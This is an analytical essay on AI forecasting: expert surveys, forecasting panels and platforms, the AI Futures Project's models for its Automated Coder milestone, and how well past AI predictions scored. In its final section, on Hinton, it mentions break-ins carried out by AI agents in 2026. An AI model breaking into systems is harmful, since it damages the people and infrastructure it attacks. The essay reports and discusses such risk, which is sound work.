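A trend line can show how fast scores are rising, but someone has to judge what score would mean that AI can do a lawyer's job, or every job. Researchers collect these judgments by surveying thousands of AI scientists, questioning a standing panel, or having a small team estimate the inputs to a model. In 2026 these groups published dates from 2028 to 2098, but the events they were forecasting differed widely in difficulty.

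### One survey, two dates

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has led the best-known survey of AI scientists four times since 2016. For the 2023 round, she wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI research venues, and 2,778 replied. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she paid respondents, usually $50, and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong opinions about AI risk would have no special reason to answer.

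Respondents date an event in one of two formats. Some are given a number of years, such as ten, and estimate how likely the event is to happen within that time. Others are given a probability, such as 50%, and estimate how many years it will take for the event to become that likely. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%.

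That year might not be anyone's own estimate. If one researcher gives an 80% chance that the event will happen by 2047 and another gives 20%, the average is 50%, so the published date is 2047, although neither researcher thinks there is a 50% chance of it happening by then.

AI Impacts asks about full automation in two ways, and in 2023 the answers were 69 years apart. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on that survey, gives a 50% chance that by 2047 "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts also asked a random subset of 774 people when every occupation would become fully automatable, again meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply, and the corresponding date was 2116.

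An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap, because the occupation question asks people to consider only feasibility and to ignore jobs such as jury service, where being human is part of the role. The two groups are also unlikely to have held different views, because AI Impacts assigns people to questions at random.

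One possible cause is the order of the questions. Respondents had to give dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers before giving one for all occupations. Picturing a surgeon at work may make automation seem harder than the phrase "every task" does, though nobody has shown this to be the cause. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether researchers expect humanity to have AI that does everything better and then "effectively sit on that for several generations". Probably few do. More likely, most respondents have no settled date in mind and make one up when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind.

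Two other surveys support that reading. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the same gap in the 2016 round, with a 50% chance of full automation of labour in 122 years, compared with 45 years for the version about tasks. In 2019, another team asked about an easier milestone, when AI could do 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives a date of 2060 for that milestone, almost the same as the 2061 and 2059 that AI Impacts got for every task in 2016 and 2022. Respondents seem to react strongly to whether a question mentions jobs and hardly at all to how demanding the milestone is.

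AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* therefore advises against quoting a single year. It pools the answers to both questions and reports a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

### Old answers and missing respondents

AI Impacts published its latest survey round in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. The forecast date for machines that can do every task moved to 2042, and the date for every occupation moved to 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the paper. Over eight years, the expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years to 18.

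These respondents had not seen METR's time-horizon chart, which first appeared in early 2025, and reasoning models were only months old. The 2042 date therefore reflects what researchers thought at the end of 2024, and is almost two years out of date as a measure of expert opinion in late 2026. In the FAQ, Grace favors releasing results early because journal publication is slow and costly, and the results are more interesting sooner. The 2023 results did come out more than a year before the journal version. But the FAQ, from October 2025, also said the 2024 results would be out "soon", and they took another eleven months.

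The other common complaint is about who replies, which can affect the results. In an earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom, 72 of the 170 respondents came from a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and only 29 from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that the survey's median date was 2040 and that the AGI specialists gave the earliest dates. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, and perhaps more reason to answer surveys about it.

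AI Impacts avoids hand-picking by inviting every author it can reach, but authors still choose whether to reply. In the latest round 10% did, and after removing people invited by mistake, the analysts had 1,580 respondents. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 round may have leaned towards alarm. It criticised the answer that newspapers quote most, a median 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, which rose to 10% in the 2024 round. Grace replies that 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, and that people who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is a good answer on the risk figure, since it shows that the number doesn't depend on committed campaigners.

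The known gaps in the survey's sample suggest that a complete sample would give earlier dates. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply than others and expected human-level AI sooner. Portfolio adds that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. If these staff expect faster progress than academics do, as their employers' public statements suggest, including more of them would also make the date earlier. They know more about unreleased models but have a larger financial stake in the answer.

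### Panels and open platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel every month. The panel's experts are AI scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy researchers. It also includes about 60 superforecasters, people who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts of AGI, collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and published three weeks later. It defines AGI as a system that is on sale and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

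Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. They then gave a date, assuming that this would happen. The median expert's answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

Dropping the assumption changes the forecast. By 2050, the chance of AGI is not 50% but roughly

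0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

For the overall probability to reach 50%, the conditional probability has to reach 62.5% (0.50/0.80). A straight line between the panel's 2050 and 2065 figures reaches that level in about 2057. The conversion is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

A question about what the panel will agree on can be resolved clearly, but people can confuse it with a question about AI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute had this problem in 2025, after it asked panelists what share of the panel would pick each of three scenarios as the best match for 2030. If every panelist is sure that 30% will pick the fastest scenario, they will all answer 30%, but that doesn't mean they see a 30% chance of fast progress. Readers pointed out the problem, and the Institute revised its report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI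 question is less prone to this confusion because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, though panelists still have to guess how reluctant the others will be to do so.

A single median also hides how unsure the panelists are. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the rest from disagreement between experts.

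Metaculus, a forecasting website, lets anyone with an account make or revise a forecast at any time, and combines the answers into a median that gives more weight to recent ones. Its question list on 26 July 2026 showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", with 1,800 to 1,900 forecasters on each. The second is harder partly because it requires physically assembling a complicated model car from instructions. An open platform avoids the delay of a survey, but *A Visualization of Changing AGI Timelines* (2026) notes that a pooled forecast can move because different people are forecasting, even if nobody has changed their mind.

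### How the AI Futures Project builds a date

"AI 2027" came out in April 2025 as a story told in dated episodes. Eli Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team had found no good scenario that followed events all the way through. The title misled many readers about the forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, in which AI research compresses years of progress into months or less, had slipped to 2028 before publication, according to co-author Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year. A forecast with a long tail of late dates has a median later than its most likely year. Alexander and others on the team had later medians still, and he suggested reading the story as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile. FutureSearch (2025),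 a forecasting company that co-wrote the timeline forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as its co-authors expected.

In December 2025, the team replaced its original model with one that has three stages (AI Futures Project, 2025). AI first automates coding, then research taste (skill at choosing experiments), and then improves itself in an intelligence explosion. The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

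The model originally dated this milestone by tracking how METR's time horizon grows with effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and extrapolating to the horizon an Automated Coder would need. But nobody knows whether that horizon is a month or a decade, or whether it is finite at all. Forecasters also disagree about how sharply the curve will bend upwards, and small differences in that assumption can move the date by years.

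In August 2026, the AI Futures Project therefore added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the team assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. In its simplest version,

months to Automated Coder = d × log₂((U₁ − 1)/(U₀ − 1))

where U₀ is the uplift today, U₁ is the uplift an Automated Coder would provide, and d is the doubling time of the excess in months. Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2, 20 and 5. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the formula gives May 2028.

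The least certain input is today's uplift. Anthropic's staff put it at about 4 in an April 2026 survey, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a floor, because METR suspected that people who expected AI to help them had avoided the study. Changing only this number, an uplift of 4 brings the date forward to autumn 2027, and 1.04 pushes it back to spring 2030. The range is narrow for such a large disagreement because the formula uses a logarithm, but the range also depends on a doubling time that the team partly inferred from employees' opinions of their own productivity.

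Faster coding doesn't speed up research by the same factor, since researchers also plan experiments and interpret results. METR (2026) gives a simple formula, similar to the one the AI Futures model uses to combine labour and compute. If coding takes up a share β of researchers' time and AI multiplies their output of code by M, while everything else stays the same, research speeds up by M^β. If β is one half, eight times the code makes research only 2.8 times as fast. This is why the AI Futures model needs research taste as a separate stage. The August version of that model also counts the time it takes to train a new model with each improvement, which makes a very fast explosion less likely.

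A third method uses the revenue of the leading AI developer, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The team guesses what such a company would earn when it reached the milestone, and extrapolates the trend to that figure. Each forecaster weights the three methods, giving uplift the most weight, and then adjusts the result by hand. For example, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, but Brendan Halstead lowered this to 60% because he thought the model was too confident.

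The forecasters' medians have moved both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2027 in January 2025 to 2028 in February and the end of 2029 in August, according to an AI Futures Project list. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, after METR revised its tests and the team shortened its assumed doubling time for the time horizon. Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). Both forecasters shortened their timelines slightly in August and moved them much further in November.

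Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took the 2025 shift towards later dates as proof that the scenario had never rested on sound analysis. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, replied that their views had changed gradually and that press reports had exaggerated the change. They are right that 2027 was never the team's median, but the team made that mistake easy by putting one forecaster's most likely year in the title. A forecast that moves by two years within eight months should also have wide error bars, whichever way it moves.

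### Do the forecasters think independently?

All three methods gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, which struck Kokotajlo and which he took as a reason for more confidence. But the same people chose the inputs to all three, and the team concedes that it may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". Its members tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, though Lifland saw results from the simple uplift formula before he set his uplift estimates.

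They also listen to each other. Kokotajlo lengthened his doubling time for uplift to five months partly out of deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher whose private estimate he also used for today's uplift. Arguments by Lifland and another colleague had moved his AGI median in February 2025. Deferring to people who know more is sensible, but then their agreement is weaker evidence. If the errors of n equally good forecasters have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of

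n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With ρ at 0.5, three forecasters count as one and a half, and 1,580 count as two. Nobody knows ρ for AI timelines. It is unlikely to be small when everyone reads the same METR charts, and thezvi described many forecasters revising their dates in response to METR's November report. The AI Futures Project's best defence is openness, because it publishes its inputs and lets readers put their own into the model. Its members also still disagree, with Lifland's April date two years later than Kokotajlo's.

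### How much of the gap is real disagreement?

| Event | Condition | Median | When forecasters answered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Science continues undisrupted | 2047 | October 2023 | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* |
| Machines can do every occupation | Science continues undisrupted | 2116 | October 2023 | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* |
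| Machines do every task better and more cheaply | As in 2023 | 2042 | December 2024 | Portfolio |
| Machines can do every occupation | As in 2023 | 2098 | December 2024 | Portfolio |
| Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo) | Not clearly stated | 2028 | By April 2025 | Astral Codex Ten |
| Automated Coder (Kokotajlo) | Not clearly stated | Mid-2028 | April 2026 | AI Futures Project |
| Automated Coder (Lifland) | Not clearly stated | Mid-2030 | April 2026 | AI Productivity |
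| Most panelists agree that AGI exists (experts) | It happens before 2100 | 2050 | April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Most panelists agree that AGI exists (superforecasters) | It happens before 2100 | 2047 | April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Weakly general AI | None | August 2028 | July 2026 | Metaculus |
| First general AI system | None | October 2032 | July 2026 | Metaculus |
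| Automated Coder (Halstead) | Progress as fast as technically feasible | Before 2030 (60% by January 2030) | August 2026 | AI Futures Project |

Kokotajlo and the expert panel are forecasting different events. Kokotajlo's date, mid-2028, is for an Automated Coder, which has to replace software engineers at one company. The panel's date, 2050, is for AGI, which has to beat most professionals in every office job. The AI Futures milestone closest to the panel's AGI is Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

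How many of the 22 years this explains depends on whose view of AI we adopt. Kokotajlo's team expects that an AI that writes all the code will speed up research on everything else, so the harder milestone will follow soon after. According to the AI Futures Project, superintelligence would have come in 2030 in the team's "AI 2040" scenario if governments had not acted. On that view, the change of event accounts for about two years. Metaculus forecasters put four years between their two milestones. A panelist who thinks that law, medicine and management each pose problems that coding skill won't solve could easily put ten or fifteen years between an Automated Coder and AGI.

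The definition matters even more when it is loose. Cybernews, a technology publication, polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026 and defined AGI as matching a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of the researchers said AGI already existed.

The forecasts also assume different conditions. The AI Futures Project announced in August 2026 that its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, its members had not agreed whether to allow for a government slowdown. The panelists had to allow for regulation, war and chip shortages, and nobody has asked them for a date without such delays, so we can't tell how many years those delays account for. Without the panel's own condition, its date would move to about 2057, which would widen the gap.

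Scott Alexander forecasts an event closer to the panel's, which helps to separate differences of definition from real disagreement. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, an undated essay, he gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The median expert's dates for AGI are 12, 16 and 20 years later. The panel's higher bar explains some of that gap, but probably not most of it. Alexander reads METR's chart as a sign that AI will reach human level on long tasks towards the early end of his range. He thinks weaknesses that are harder to measure, such as AI's poor awareness of its own situation, are shrinking about as fast. He lists developments that would prove him wrong, including a shortage of computing power from about 2028 and an inability of AI to learn on the job.

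Both groups have given views on when a model will complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The record in April 2026 was 1.5 hours. The panel's median expert said 2030 and its median superforecaster 2028. Reaching eight hours takes 2.4 doublings, which would happen by early 2027 at the doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months that AI Futures Project forecasters assumed that same April. Even at METR's slowest historical pace, a doubling every 196 days, it would happen in August 2027. The median expert must have expected the trend to slow sharply, and the gap of about three years between 2030 and early 2027 does not come from different definitions of AGI.

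## How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

Comparing the accuracy of earlier forecasts is one way to choose between the median expert's date for eight-hour software tasks and the date from the trend line. Researchers have scored a few dozen AI forecasts that specified dates, enough to show some recurring errors but too few to rank forecasters with much confidence.

### Scoring a probability

The most common score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score,

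(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Kokotajlo's 4% for the 2026 acceleration, which Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Quickly, There's No Time*, scores (0.04 − 1)², or 0.92.

A single bad score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose that 25 unrelated events each have a 4% chance, and one of them happens. A forecaster who said 4% every time scores 0.92 on that event and 0.0016 on each of the other 24, for an average of 0.04. A forecaster who said 40% every time gets a better score on the event that happened, 0.36, but averages 0.17, so anyone who looked only at that event would pick the worse forecaster.

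Over many events, the rule rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is q, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q. The rule is weaker at separating very small probabilities. When an unlikely event happens, a forecaster who said 1% scores 0.98 and one who said 0.01% scores 0.9998, although the second gave the event a probability a hundred times smaller. Some researchers prefer the logarithmic score, −ln p, which gives those two forecasters 4.6 and 9.2. The choice of score matters for forecasts of catastrophe because people disagree about probabilities this small.

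When forecasters predict a number, such as a benchmark score, they give a range, and the test is how often the result falls inside it. About one result in ten should fall outside a 90% range.

### Two contests that began before ChatGPT

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered prize money for forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks in each of the next four summers. Paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind took part. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, tested language models. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems that Steinhardt's group had released, and MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level.

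Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that the forecasters expected the best system to solve 12.7% of MATH by 30 June 2022, up from 6.9% when they made the forecast. The result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results lay in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress on a video-recognition benchmark was also somewhat faster than they expected, while progress on resisting deliberately misleading images was somewhat slower.

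How accurate a forecast appears for one benchmark on one date can depend on when a result is published. Google published the MATH result on the day the question closed. If Google had published it a day later, the record would still have been near 7%, and the same forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic.

Hypermind's software stopped forecasters from entering very wide ranges, which explains some of the miss, but the result was still a surprise. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, whose software had no such limit. The 50.3% score was around the 75th percentile of their forecast for MATH in 2026, but it was reached four years before then. Steinhardt himself had been surprised that the Hypermind crowd expected more than 50% by 2025.

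Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for the following year and did much better. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) gives the results as 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, which fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better still. Hypermind's forecasters badly underestimated MMLU again, with a median of 72.5% when Steinhardt published his own forecast. A participant in the contest later said he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result months before the public did.

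The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, was larger. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts on 172 questions about AI, pandemics, climate and nuclear weapons, and tried to persuade one another where they disagreed. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions had known answers. The superforecasters and the specialists had both given low probabilities to what happened on four of the AI questions.

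| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

AI systems reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups had forecast this poorly, with Brier scores of 0.84 for the specialists and 0.95 for the other group, though the specialists had thought the outcome almost four times as likely as the other group did.

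The superforecasters and specialists did not underestimate every technology. They were too optimistic about green hydrogen, which cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the specialists. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Individually, they were no more accurate than two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but even that didn't beat trend extrapolation. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen.

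The Institute also hoped to learn whose long-term warnings deserve trust, but it found no relationship between short-run accuracy and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. So far, politicians can't use accuracy on short-run questions, such as the Olympiad result, to decide whether to believe Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20%.

### Forecasts for 2025

By the start of 2025, forecasters had seen several such surprises. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of that year from 421 people. Most were readers who worked in AI, expected very fast progress and worried about it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results.

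| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

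Forecasters did much better than in 2022. Their results are little help in choosing between short and long timelines, because respondents who expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Someone can predict benchmark results correctly and still believe that the benchmarks measure the wrong thing.

Forecasts about consequences were worse. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the danger its models posed in several areas. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Many respondents doubted that AI could meaningfully help non-experts make such weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% on every question, but there were only three questions and OpenAI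 itself decided the answers.

Forecasters also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualized revenue, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. They overestimated the share of Americans who would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, predicting 2% when the result was about 0.6%.

### How the AI 2027 team graded itself

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario "AI 2027" with real events by calculating a pace for each quantity, where 1 means that it moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. A Brier score doesn't apply because the scenario gave values and dates without a probability for each. For example, the scenario came out in April 2025 and had the leading company worth $500 billion in June, while OpenAI was worth that much in October. That growth took roughly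 six months instead of the scenario's two, a pace of about one third.

The team graded 15 such predictions, covering benchmarks, coding time horizons, company finances, computing power and how much AI speeds up research. It estimated that overall progress in 2025 was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Progress on SWE-Bench Verified was far behind. The team had expected the record score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%.

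The 65% depends on several choices. The team averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. To its credit, the team used the lowest of the three figures as its headline. The time-horizon grade is harder to settle. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the team's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on its published graph, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw the graph, so 0.66 seems the fairer grade for what the team told them.

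The team had to estimate the actual research speed-up as well as forecast it. It had set its starting value before METR ran a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. It then lowered its estimate for early 2025, and its estimate for the end of the year came out near the original starting value, so the speed-up appeared to have barely grown. A team member explained in a reply at Second Thoughts that the low grade mostly reflected this lower estimate of the speed-up's level, and much less a change in how fast it was growing.

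In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) added a note to the post raising the pace to about 75%, and in August the team's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put it at 70 to 90%. By then the team had removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, presumably including the missed one on SWE-Bench Verified, so some of the rise may come from the change in questions. The August post also reports clear failures. The worst was the prediction for a survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, which had not happened.

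In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's acceleration of research at Anthropic was five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario, if METR's estimates for the company were right. The same month, Naam judged that the scenario greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. These verdicts can all be correct because they concern different quantities, but people who want to praise or dismiss the scenario can cite only the one that supports their view.

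A simpler problem with other self-graded records is that their predictions lack probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Without probabilities, nobody can tell whether that 48% hit rate is good, since an author could score 100% by predicting only near-certainties. An outsider's grading of "Situational Awareness", a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, partly addresses this. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as wrong (that open-source models would fade) and four as unsettled, and states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

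### Famous misses in both directions

Most people know of failed AI forecasts through single remarks. Geoffrey Hinton and Dario Amodei made two of the best known, and both expected too much of AI. Two others came from sceptics: Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, on Lex Fridman's podcast, and the economist Bryan Caplan, in a public bet.

| Forecaster and date | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
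|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | "People should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would do better | Five years, perhaps ten | Hospitals still train and hire radiologists |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | Three to six months | Probably missed across the industry; close or met later at Anthropic |
| LeCun, January 2022 | A model trained on text won't know that an object on a table moves when the table does: "it's never gonna learn about this" | None, even for a "GPT-5000" | GPT-4 could answer such questions in 2023 |
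| Caplan, January 2023 | No AI will get A grades on five of six of his economics exams | January 2029 | GPT-4 got an A on one that March |

Hinton combined a capability forecast with a recommendation, and the recommendation would have been bad advice even if the forecast had been nearly right, because radiologists do more than read images. They also talk to patients and other doctors, perform procedures and are responsible for their mistakes. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

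Amodei's forecast is harder to grade because he didn't say whose code he meant. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding product said AI now generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a lower figure, over 80% of the code the company merged in May. If a company that builds the tools was in that range months after the September 2025 deadline, the industry as a whole had almost certainly not reached 90% by then. But the forecast may have come true at Anthropic about a year late, which is a different sort of failure from never coming true.

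Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" predicted some developments too late and others too early. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that had not appeared by the spring of 2025, according to Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten. Alexander considers the essay a remarkable success overall, but he was working with Kokotajlo when he wrote that. People also remember the essay partly because so much of it came true, and nobody has gone back to grade similar essays that were forgotten.

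### Do forecasters underestimate capabilities and overestimate effects?

The cases suggest that people underestimate how fast AI will improve on tests and overestimate how soon it will change work and society. There is some evidence for the first claim, but it is weak. Steinhardt's first round, the persuasion tournament and the 2025 survey covered 11 tests, counting the Olympiad. Forecasts were too low on seven, about right on two, and too high on two (SWE-Bench Verified and the misleading images). If each of the nine misses had been equally likely to be too high or too low, at least seven would have been too low about 9% of the time. The evidence is weaker than this figure implies because the misses share causes. Better reasoning in language models raised the results on MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad together.

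The bias also depends on who is forecasting and when. Generalists' forecasts in 2021 and 2022 were far too low, while AI specialists did somewhat better and the AI-focused crowd's 2025 forecasts were nearly right. Specialists are still being surprised. Before METR's report on Anthropic, Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Zvi. METR estimated that progress was about twice the historical pace, mostly because of AI.

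The second half of the rule has weaker support. Radiology, propaganda and public concern fit it. Revenue contradicts it, since even enthusiasts underestimated revenue by almost half. Their low estimate for weapons assistance also contradicts it, if a company's danger rating counts as an effect. These are also only a handful of cases, chosen because they were memorable. Another explanation fits them about as well. Forecasters could extend a run of past scores to predict benchmark results, but in 2025 they had much less data of that kind about AI's effects, so their forecasts of effects were further off in both directions.

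For the eight-hour software tasks, I would favor the trend's date of 2027 over the median expert's 2030, because trend extrapolation matched or beat the tournament's forecasters, and forecasters have underestimated progress on tests more often than they have overestimated it. But the advantage is modest. In early 2022 the trend on MATH was nearly flat, and extending it would have missed the jump to 50%.

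### Can AI systems forecast better?

If people find forecasting hard, AI systems might eventually do it for them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds that models are probably level with superforecasters on general questions. However, *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that professional forecasters still led every individual bot on another leaderboard, FutureEval. It also cautions against relying on papers that test models on questions whose answers are already known, because those answers can leak into the material a model reads.

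Predicting research is closer to predicting AI progress, and the results are poor. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built questions from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the method behind an advance from four options 79% of the time. Asked whether a described advance would happen by a given date, it was right 49% of the time, less than the 57% it would have scored by always answering "no". When it had to name a date, its answers were nine and a half months too late on average.

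That lateness resembles the superforecasters' mistake with the Olympiad, but part of it may come from the test's design. The test asked for dates only for advances that had already appeared by March 2026. It left out advances that seemed just as likely but still haven't happened, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's dates would tend to look too late.

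## What have prominent scientists predicted, and on what evidence?

Scientists' track records do not yet show whose long-range warnings about AI deserve trust, so readers have to judge the warnings by the reasons behind them. In 2026, scientists based their warnings on published trends in test scores, private data from AI companies, theoretical arguments about how training shapes a model's aims, and analogies with other technologies.

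### Hinton's changing dates

For most of his career, Hinton assumed that machines smarter than people were a long way off. In May 2023, just after leaving Google, he wrote on Twitter that he now predicted 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence". His main reason was theoretical. He had come to think that digital intelligence might be better than biological intelligence because copies of a digital model can pool what each of them learns, which people can't do.

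Hinton's view of the danger has also shifted. In December 2024, he put the chance of extinction within three decades at 10 to 20%. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within one decade at over 10%. Hinton said that 10% over that period was not an unreasonable estimate, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. A 10% risk in each of three decades compounds to 27% (1 − 0.9³), which is above his earlier range.

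In early November he told the Guardian that an AI "Chernobyl" could come that year or the next. He meant a worldwide blackout, or an attack that stops the global payment system for a week, as 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026) reported. He compared that summer's break-ins by AI agents to the smaller nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The analogy shows how serious an accident he has in mind, but the history of reactors is not evidence of how soon a large AI accident will follow a small one. He also said he was no doomer, though the headline of TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing* (2026) quotes his gloomiest remark.

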